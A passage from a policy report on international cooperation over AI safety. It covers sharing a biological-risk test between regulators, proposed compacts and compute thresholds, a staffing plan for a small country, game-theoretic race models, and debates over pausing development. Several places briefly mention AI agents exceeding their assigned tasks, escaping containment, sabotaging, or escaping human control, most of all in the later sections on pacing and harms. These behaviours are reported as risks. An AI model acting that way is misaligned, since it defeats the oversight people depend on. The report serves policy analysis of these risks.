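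Diplomats are short of time too. Over roughly six weeks in summer 2026, G7 leaders discussed AI in Évian, a US-led group on technology supply chains met in Washington, the UN held its Global Dialogue in Geneva, and China hosted a world AI conference in Shanghai. On 7 July, the Dialogue overlapped with two other UN-backed events in Geneva. A ministry with two AI diplomats could not have followed all three. In 2027, the second Dialogue, the Geneva summit, the UN review and the G20 summit will take place within seven months.

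A small ministry can choose the meetings that will settle something it needs. Tanner and colleagues also report a suggestion that the UN should coordinate existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra, instead of creating new frameworks. This would help small states if those bodies accepted the UN's coordination and held fewer meetings.

### Sharing a test for dangerous biological knowledge

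Research and capacity-building work best when people share what they know, but misuse prevention sometimes requires secrecy. The World Internet Conference calls for low-cost public tools in local languages and a boundary between public and confidential information about incidents. A government still has to decide whether a particular test should be public or confidential.

Suppose an institute in country A has written 500 questions that test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The regulator in country B wants a copy. Companies and universities in B adapt open-weight models for medical use, and a new law requires the regulator to check these models before hospitals buy them.

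B has a good case for seeing A's questions and marking guide. A's published scores cover only the original models, and adapting a model can change its knowledge or its refusals. A company that B turns down may also go to court, where the regulator would have to defend a test it had never seen. But if the questions and marking guide leaked, A could not get them back. They would show an attacker which steps are hardest, and a developer could train a model on them.

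The two countries should start from the decision B has to make. B's regulator needs to know whether a model is too dangerous for general sale, and it can find that out without owning all 500 questions.

| What A could offer | What B would gain | Remaining difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores for models that B sends | A basis for its decisions | B has to trust A and wait |
| Supervised visits to A's institute | A check on A's marking | Visitors may remember some questions |
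| A harmless substitute test | A first check that B can run itself | It may miss a dangerous model |
| The full test | Independence from A | A leak would be permanent |

A could reasonably offer everything except the full test. The substitute would contain questions about harmless microbes that require similar laboratory skills. In the first year, B would run it on all 40 models it has to check, and A would run the secret test on the same 40. If the same models scored high on both tests, B could afterwards send A only the ten that score highest on the substitute. Because companies in B may not want to hand over their models, A would promise to delete them after testing.

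To check the marking, two specialists from B would visit A and re-mark 30 randomly chosen answers. If A had marked 10% of all answers wrongly, the specialists would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. They could also testify in court about the quality of the test without revealing the questions.

If this worked for a year, A could lend B 50 new questions that nobody else had. A leak would then expose only those 50, and A would know whose copy had leaked. A shouldn't lend questions to a government that it suspects of having a biological weapons programme, even if that government's regulator is honest.

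Refusing all help is also risky. B might write its own test and store it less securely, or approve models without testing them. An adapted model that B failed to catch could then help someone attack A.

### What the published packages include

Several organisations have published packages that combine these forms. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report proposes five joint actions: coordinating tests, verifying that developers keep their safety commitments, reporting and responding to incidents, governing agents and open models, and building capacity in other countries. It recommends trying them in controlled pilots.

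The 2025 framework from the same World Internet Conference programme is more ambitious. It proposes a UN platform mandated by the General Assembly, development funds for poorer countries, a way to settle disputes, and procedures for joint action in an emergency.

The third package is a compact that covers only extreme risks. The Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group sets it out in *The Essential Convergence* (2026). According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the compact has five pillars: an accord on unacceptable uses, common standards for managing frontier risks, an exchange for incident reports, an international insurance scheme, and dual approval before the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

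| | Joint actions (2026) | UN-centred framework (2025) | Compact on extreme risks (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis | Testing, verification, incidents, capacity | The same, plus finance, law enforcement and disputes | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
| Whom it would bind | Nobody | States, if they later sign conventions | States that join, and developers that sell to them |
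| Role of computing power | No fixed threshold | Calls for international rules on it | Threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations |
| Notable omission | Military AI | Retraining and income support | Jobs and everyday harms such as fraud |

None of the three includes retraining or income support among its main measures, so a government that adopted any of them would still have to plan for disruption at work.

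The threshold in the compact counts the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 advanced chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, described this range as "the threshold level to decide high risk AI models", as quoted by ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch. The threshold does not cap development, because a developer that crossed it would take on duties such as tests before release but could go on to train a model ten times larger.

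The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's essay about the compact, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), describes a "rough consensus" forming around this level, citing South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill. This overstates the agreement, because the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold ten times lower. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have extra duties in the EU but none under the compact.

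The threshold would also go out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, and the new model would fall below the threshold. The essay accepts that states would have to review the number and proposes combining the threshold with a check on what the model can do.

Other parts of these packages come closer to a cap on development. Dual approval could keep a finished scientific model off the market, though its developer could still build it. The accord on unacceptable uses would cover systems "capable of irreversible loss of human control". States would be limiting deployment if they agreed not to use or release such a system, but capping development if they agreed not to build one. The 2025 framework would let states jointly suspend hazardous research in an emergency,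 which would be a temporary cap on particular projects.

A government that rejects caps could accept a threshold that triggers a safety case, but not one that triggers a ban on development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by scientists from several countries, calls for developers to make a convincing safety case before they deploy a model above certain capability thresholds. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would prohibit the development of AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards exist.

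The compact's most useful idea for a country without a leading developer is what the Strategic Foresight Group calls demand-side governance. Such a country can set safety conditions when it buys AI systems, certifies them or connects them to public infrastructure. But its influence depends on the size of its market, because a developer can decline to sell there. Buyers may also turn to a cheaper model that nobody has tested. Developers would find a condition harder to ignore if several countries adopted it. The launch panel also discussed using minerals as leverage, but that would turn a disagreement about safety into a trade dispute.

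### An illustrative two-year plan

The plan below is an illustration for a country of about 20 million people with no leading AI developer. The country has 30 specialists: 14 in cybersecurity, seven in machine learning, four in biology, and five in law, statistics or diplomacy. A government using the plan would need to adjust these numbers and the others in it.

| Work | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–24 |
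| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Societal adaptation | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Incident warning | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Misuse prevention | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Joint testing | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Standards and purchasing rules | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint research | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reserve | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

The team starts with work that doesn't depend on progress elsewhere. Its cybersecurity specialists set up the contact point and help hospitals test their backups. They take turns on call, but the national cybersecurity agency staffs the desk, because covering one seat around the clock would take about five people, a sixth of the team.

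The team expands its testing once it has learned from a partner, and leaves research until the second year because other countries are already funding it. By then the team should know which problem it is unusually well placed to study, perhaps fraud in a language that large developers neglect.

| Month | First result to look for | If it succeeds | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Two partners answer an unannounced night call within an hour | Add three partners | Repeat the test, then replace a partner that fails again |
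| 6 | Ten hospitals restore their records within a day | Extend the drills to power and water companies | Move two people from the reserve to hospitals |
| 9 | Public research grants require screened DNA | Draft a law for private buyers | Ask researchers which suppliers they still need |
| 12 | The team repeats a partner's test and gets a similar score | Lead part of a joint exercise | Stop independent testing and use the partner's results |
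| 18 | Three neighbours adopt the same purchasing clause | Add independent audits to the clause | Keep only the duties that suppliers accept |
| 24 | Outside reviewers identify decisions that the work changed | Request ten more specialists | End any work that changed none |

For the test in month 12, scores could count as "similar" if they differ by no more than ten percentage points, about as much as chance alone could produce if each team ran 200 tasks. The purchasing clause would require suppliers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the period the Geneva essay suggests, and to say which version of their model independent testers had examined.

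The biggest danger to the plan is losing staff. If 20% of the specialists left each year, the ministry would lose six in the first year, more than its whole reserve. It would have to recruit continuously and make sure at least two people understood each task. A serious incident could also occupy half the team for a month, so the ministry should decide beforehand what work to interrupt. Testing models already on the market is usually the easiest work to postpone.

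With only 30 people for six tasks, a small country can rely on others for research and testing. It needs its own staff to restore the hospitals' records and answer the country's telephone, because no foreign institute will do either. A country with many DNA suppliers might reasonably move three people from adaptation to misuse prevention. Retraining and income support stay with the labour ministry, which needs economists more than AI specialists.

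### One agreement or several

Partners also have to decide whether to combine the forms of cooperation in one agreement. The Strategic Foresight Group wants the pillars of its compact to work as one system, with shared definitions and compatible standards. Separate agreements can also share definitions, so partners must still decide whether ending one should end the others.

The best argument for a single agreement is that it lets states trade contributions. Suppose country A would lose 2 points by screening DNA orders and gain 4 from help with testing, while country B would lose 1 point by giving that help and gain 3 from A's screening. Neither would contribute without getting something in return, but if they trade, each gains 2 points overall.

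The drawback is that a single agreement can fail all at once. Suppose partners have five agreements, each with an independent 10% chance of collapse every year. If they are separate, about four of the five will survive two years on average. If the collapse of any one ends the rest, there is only a 35% chance that any will survive that long. Linking may also make states more careful, because they would lose the other agreements if they cheated on one. But linking would have to cut each agreement's risk of collapse from 10% to about 2% a year to preserve as much cooperation as separate agreements would.

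Separate agreements have let some useful cooperation continue when other cooperation stopped. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. But separate agreements can't protect cooperation from a government that wants to end all of it. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States, including those on climate and drugs.

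The Geneva essay argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime, and cites aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as fields that started with narrow measures. Aviation does not fit this pattern neatly, because the 1944 Chicago Convention covered airspace, aircraft registration and technical standards, and created an organisation to maintain those standards. But governments had decades of experience with aircraft by then, and they have much less with advanced AI.

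A framework convention is a compromise between the two designs. States first agree on aims and definitions, then add protocols that each state can join separately. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. For AI, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap for ordering priorities through the UN. Such a roadmap could identify which protocols to negotiate first, so that the hard ones don't delay the easy ones.

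Partners could then link only those measures that can be traded for each other, such as DNA screening and help with testing. They should keep incident warning out of any such trade, and the warning agreement should state that it continues even if every other agreement between them lapses.

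## Whether these measures reduce the danger while development continues

Better safeguards may lead AI developers to release more powerful systems sooner, just as better brakes may lead drivers to take corners faster. Economists call this risk compensation. If AI developers behave this way, governments could share research, test systems together and agree on standards without reducing the danger.

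### How rivals can cancel out a safety gain

Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident in any year equals the speed of development divided by the level of safety. At speed 2 and safety 10, the chance is 20%. If joint research doubles safety to 20, the chance falls to 10%. But if rival developers respond by speeding up to 4, the chance returns to 20%, and at speed 5 it rises to 25%. In this model, the yearly risk falls only if speed grows by a smaller proportion than safety.

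| | Speed | Safety | Chance of an accident each year | Chance over ten units of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the research | 2 | 10 | 20% | 67% |
| Safety doubles, speed stays the same | 2 | 20 | 10% | 41% |
| Safety doubles, rivals speed up | 5 | 20 | 25% | 44% |

Ten units of progress take five years at speed 2 and two years at speed 5. The faster rivals face a higher risk each year but for fewer years, so doubling safety still cuts the total risk from 67% to 44%. If development continues beyond ten units, the yearly risk is the better measure.

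The formula understates the danger from fast developers in one respect, because it keeps safety at 20 however fast they go. In practice, safety methods take time to work out, so a faster race would leave developers with worse ones at each level of capability.

### Teams that cut corners to win

The formula doesn't explain why rivals would speed up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives this from the incentives of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

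Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at enmity 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best, given what the others choose.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and the top of the range. With a range of 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible capability to the strongest.

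| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls when skill matters more than recklessness. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so do two teams that know they are close. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research resembled the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores, so the last column is a closer match.

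Cooperation could raise or lower the risk. Rivals learn more about each other's capabilities through joint testing, which may make them less careful. But in one calculation, if working together halved the enmity between two teams that already knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42% without any limit on development. The calculation assumes that no team can discover an easier way to be safe, so it leaves out the main purpose of joint research.

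### When a safety discovery backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race between two rival states to deploy a technology that can become safer as they learn more about it. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a limited version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but at a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

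In one example from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's preliminary draft (2022), the limited version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and enmity is fairly low. Two evenly matched states can both settle for the limited version if the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, but both always deploy the powerful version if its risk is below about 17%.

Suppose a shared discovery cuts the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16%. Both states then switch to the powerful version, and in this example the chance that their race ends in disaster rises from about 9% to about 17%. The discovery would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make the two states safer than they were at the start.

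Sharing safety research can lead to risk compensation, in which countries deploy more powerful AI because it has been made safer. This is less likely between bitter enemies, who would deploy the powerful version anyway, so making it safer reduces the danger. Risk compensation is a bigger problem among rivals who still show some restraint, because they may abandon it. Sharing safety research with friends may therefore be less safe than governments might expect.

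Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a chance may gamble on a technology it barely understands, whereas a state that has caught up can achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they have a large one, or work on making a less powerful system safer so that states choose it instead.

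Whether alignment research reduces the danger depends partly on what developers do with a partial success. If a method stops most sabotage by AI agents, a company might let the agents run a power grid that it would otherwise have kept under human control.

### What rivals should know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises the finding that ignorance is safest. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. The 2023 paper adds luck and calls how much a small lead matters "decisiveness". If one of two equally capable states gives up a tenth of its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

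When states learn each other's capabilities, the weaker one has little reason to gamble if the gap is large, but both cut corners if it is small. In an example with high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Knowing no state's capability, including one's own, is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but few governments could arrange such ignorance.

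The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. But revealing who is ahead can also speed up a race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later.

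These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, and because building more missiles isn't the same as neglecting safety.

Races in which the loser's accidents also matter are closer to AI, since several developers run powerful systems at once. In a model of such a race, with maximum enmity and neither state knowing its own or its rival's capability, each state takes half as much care when both states' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count. Here too, states free-ride on each other's precautions, which common standards could prevent if the partners can verify compliance.

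### Races in which developers hold back

In other work on races, better safety research makes developers more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk unless a firm gets ahead of it, in which case a disaster could end both firms' profits.

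Suppose that going at full speed together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that being ahead of safety research carries a constant yearly risk. If safety research moves at half of full speed, the firms do better by keeping to its pace whenever the risk is above 5% a year. If it moves at 80% of full speed, that threshold falls to 2%. Better safety research therefore reduces the profit that firms give up by being careful, because they can advance faster without getting ahead of it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, better safety research made the reckless choice less dangerous.

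The firms may still race even when both would gain by holding back, because each expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen even if safety research moves almost as fast as development. Restraint is also harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a time, since it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason for cooperation to include disclosure of what developers are building, as well as help in making it safe.

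*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that if the winner gains a big enough advantage, rivals will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. The conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions, especially about how much the winner gains and whether rivals can respond to each other in time.

### Finding out how developers behave

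All these results follow from assumptions about incentives, not from measurements of what AI developers do after a safety gain. The best-known evidence on risk compensation concerns cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of safety rules by driving more dangerously. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because developers, unlike most drivers, are competing with each other for a market worth trillions.

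A direct test would be possible. If 40 product teams wanted a new safeguard for AI agents, an institute could give it to 20 of them, chosen by lot, and to the other 20 six months later. It could then compare how soon the teams in each group released their products, how long they tested them and what their agents could do without permission.

The institute could also measure how much of the safety gain the teams gave up. If laboratory tests predicted that the safeguard would cut incidents from 4 to 1 per million tasks, and teams using it had 2, they would have offset a third of the benefit. If they had more than 4, the safeguard would have increased incidents. But teams may behave better while an institute is watching, and an experiment with products can't show how two governments would react in an arms race.

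Records of companies' decisions would help show whether better safeguards lead them to take more risks. Minutes showing that a company shortened its testing because it had a better safeguard would be evidence of this risk compensation. A faster release alone would not be, because the company may have bought more chips.

### The case for limits

Some people think that cooperation can't succeed without limits on development, whatever developers do with the gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argues that nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, and that anyone who builds one with methods like today's will probably cause human extinction. It wants an international agreement to stop development before anyone builds such a system. A statement published in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence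 until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories included Hinton and Bengio.

On this view, most of the measures in earlier sections depend on people surviving the first failure. An incident report is useful if engineers can correct the fault before the next attempt, and a hospital's backups are useful if the hospital survives. Tests can show how a system behaves while people can switch it off, but the most important case is the first system that people can't switch off.

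Cooperation could also distract governments from limiting development. Ministers who have signed a research agreement can say they have acted, and each modest success makes the next generation of systems look more acceptable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, which gives supporters of limits a reason to dispute the claim that only lesser measures are realistic.

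The best reply is that people already face harms that a ban on future systems would not remove. A government that refused to screen DNA orders or share incident warnings until its rivals accepted a ban would be less safe in the meantime and no more likely to get the ban. The same officials can pursue both safety agreements and a ban. Supporters of limits have not shown that such agreements make politicians less willing to accept limits.

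The point about surviving the first failure is much harder to answer. If MIRI is right about how likely that failure is, better tests and faster warnings won't be enough. Its critics have to show that researchers will solve the problem in time, or that developers will notice the danger and stop.

### Cooperation as preparation for limits

Others see these measures as preparation for limits on development. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for research on verification, so that states could check one another's safety claims. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have since signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier development.

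Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what agents could do beyond their assigned task. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

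His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, added principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

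The plan starts with evaluators because firms won't slow down for rivals they can't observe. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). *Racing to Ruin*, the paper that recounts these remarks, finds that rivals race until disaster strikes if they distrust each other enough, but that two rational firms with high trust are very unlikely to do so.

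*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more direct route from cooperation to limits. The leading state shares some of its technical knowledge with another state, which gives up one kind of dangerous technology in return. Both keep the bargain because each would lose by breaking it. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states similarly give up weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear power.

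The main objection is that nobody has to use the tools once they exist. The American and Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped enforce a limit that the two governments had already agreed on. Transparency can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. A partly built verification system could therefore be worse than none for a time.

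Critics also doubt whether a leading company should design the safeguards for its own industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by trying to lead on safety, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence. These objections are good reasons for a public body, rather than the companies, to choose the embedded evaluators and decide what happens when a company falls short, but neither shows that embedded evaluators are a bad idea.

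### The case against cooperating with a rival

The third group regards a lead in AI as too valuable to risk. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

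*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes governments racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. It describes a racing government as one that avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

People who care about safety can still argue for racing. If a country that is six months ahead shares a training method that saves its rival two months, it loses a third of its lead, including time it could have spent on its own safety tests. The rival may promise the same openness but hide its best work, and a democracy with a free press will find cheating harder than a dictatorship will. An international body that starts by collecting incident reports could also later ask for the power to approve systems.

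Beijing has a similar suspicion. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", Romero reports. Amodei had said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed tighter controls on chip exports. Chinese officials could reasonably read that as a request to accept second place. Sullivan thought they saw earlier American proposals as a trap.

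As with joint research, the objection is strongest against sharing methods that make a system more useful, and much weaker against sharing incident warnings or containment tests. Refusing all contact also carries risks. A careless rival's AI agents can break into American hospitals' computers, and false fears about a rival's progress can drive a race. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

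*Against racing to AGI* accepts key parts of the racers' worldview but argues that racing faces severe difficulties even judged by national self-interest alone. A leader gives up little by cooperating unless a lead of a few months would be decisive. In that case, sharing would sacrifice a major advantage, but the race would also be at its most dangerous because both sides would cut corners on safety. China would find an agreement most convincing if it imposed the same duties on both countries, regardless of which is ahead.

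### Which harms depend on the pace

Fudenberg and Koh make different assumptions about what happens when development stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from building something new, so stopping ends it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that has already outrun safety research remains dangerous during a pause. Each assumption fits different AI harms.

| Harm | If development slowed tomorrow | What cooperation can do at the present pace |
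| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker uses an open-weight model already in circulation | The danger would remain | Screen DNA orders and repair software |
| A government mistakes an AI accident for an attack | The danger would remain | Warn the other side quickly |
| Agents escape because of a careless configuration | Fewer new systems, but the same carelessness | Set and inspect containment standards |
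| AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them | Defenders could catch up | Give defenders early access and pay for repairs |
| Firms stop hiring beginners | Schools and governments would have longer to adjust | Compare data and prepare income support |
| A far more capable system escapes human control | Researchers would have longer to find a solution | Share alignment research, with no assurance that it will be ready |

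The measures in the first three rows are worthwhile however fast development proceeds, although developers could still offset some of the benefit of better containment. For the measures in the other rows, cooperation has to keep up with development, and its ability to do so depends on how far behind it starts.

Suppose developers will build a dangerous kind of system in two years, and researchers need three years to learn how to control it. If joint research cuts that time by a quarter, researchers will finish three months late, and a slight slowdown in development would give them enough time. If it cuts the time by a third, no slowdown is necessary. But if researchers need ten years, cutting that by a quarter still leaves them five and a half years late. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two makes sense if the problem is close to the three-year case, while MIRI, in calling for a halt, assumes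 something more like the ten-year case.
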